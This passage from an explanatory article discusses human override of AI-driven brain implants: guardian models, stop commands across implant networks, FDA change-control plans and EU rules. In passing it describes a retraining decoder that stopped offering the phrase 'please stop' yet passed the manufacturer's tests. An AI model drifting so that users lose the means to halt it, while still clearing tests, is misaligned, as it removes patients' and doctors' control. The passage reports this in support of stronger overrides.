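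Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a further check for implants with large AI models, a "guardian model" meant to keep the system acting in its user's interests. The guardian model can react in milliseconds, faster than any human. But if it reads the same brain signals as the main model and has trained on similar data, it may misread the user in the same way, so it can't replace a switch that works without either model.

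The override also needs protection from other people. An unlocked switch would let a stranger silence the user, but too much security might keep out a doctor in an emergency. Sirbu and colleagues want network access limited to authorised parties and note that no standard protocol for this exists yet. A switch that only returns the device to safe, fixed settings can be made easier to access than one that changes the device's software, because misusing it does less damage.

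### Stopping a network of implants

Sirbu and colleagues recommend that each unit in a network of brain implants run its own closed loop, and that the whole system keep working without a central control chip. They base this on SCALO, a design from Yale University that links several implants by radio, each with its own processor. Such a network could respond to a seizure at several sites in the brain. The recommendation makes the device more reliable, because the patient still receives treatment if communication fails or one unit breaks down, but it may also make the device harder to stop.

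That property is useful in a treatment but makes an override harder. A stop command has to reach only one chip in a centrally controlled system, but it has to reach every unit in a system without central control. If each of four units has a 99% chance of receiving the command, and failures are independent, all four receive it only 96% of the time. In the other 4%, at least one unit keeps stimulating while the patient or doctor believes that everything has stopped.

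Engineers could require each unit to confirm that it has stopped, and repeat the stop command until every unit has done so. This doesn't help with a unit that has lost its radio link, and the design is meant to keep working when links are lost. Each unit could switch itself off whenever it loses contact, but then the patient would lose treatment with every interruption.

A better compromise would let a unit that loses contact keep treating the patient under its last approved rule, within its fixed limits, but not change that rule until contact is restored. The unit would also need an emergency stop that works without the network, such as a magnet held against the head. Sirbu and colleagues support letting clinicians adjust and repair implants, so nothing in their proposal rules this out, but they don't say how a doctor would stop a unit that has lost contact.

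### The rules for devices that learn

In the United States, most long-term implants are Class III (high-risk) devices, which the FDA must approve before they go on sale. Sirbu and colleagues trace this system to a 1976 law. The system is based on the assumption that a device stays as it was when approved, and manufacturers generally have to seek approval again before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. They couldn't seek approval for each change to a decoder that changes every night.

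In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients, so it could apply to a decoder that refits itself.

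For a cursor implant, a plan might allow nightly changes to the weights, provided that each new version passes a prompted test and the old one remains available. It would not allow the company to add a chatbot that writes the user's emails, because the device must keep its approved purpose. The regulator thus controls the rule for making changes, which is the control a fast-changing device needs. The plan's weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the tests. If they measure accuracy only over the messages a user attempts, the decoder that loses "please stop" will pass.

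One of the European Union's two sets of rules, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021, although some older high-risk devices may stay on the market under their previous certificates until the end of 2027. An independent assessor, called a notified body, examines an implant before sale and must approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that contain AI and need such an assessment. The devices must keep logs, and the people who supervise them must be able to understand their limits, override their output and stop them, which is close to what Richter asks for. If a system keeps learning after sale, its manufacturer must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become later training data, as happened with the decoder that stopped offering "please stop". As in the United States, changes that the manufacturer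 specified at the first assessment don't require a new one. These duties don't yet apply to implants, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It sets out principles for protecting freedom of thought and the privacy of brain data, but it is not legally binding. Sirbu and colleagues want to go further and make psychological continuity, a person's sense of remaining the same self, a right in itself. They cite Chile, which has added protection for brain data to its constitution.

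Such a right might have strengthened Rita Leggett's case for keeping her implant, but it would not have kept NeuroVista in business. Her device depended on a custom handheld unit that only NeuroVista supplied. Sirbu and colleagues therefore recommend that implants work with common wireless technologies, so that someone else could take over maintaining them. A successor would also need the software and money to do this, and regulators could require a company to set both aside before the first patient has surgery.
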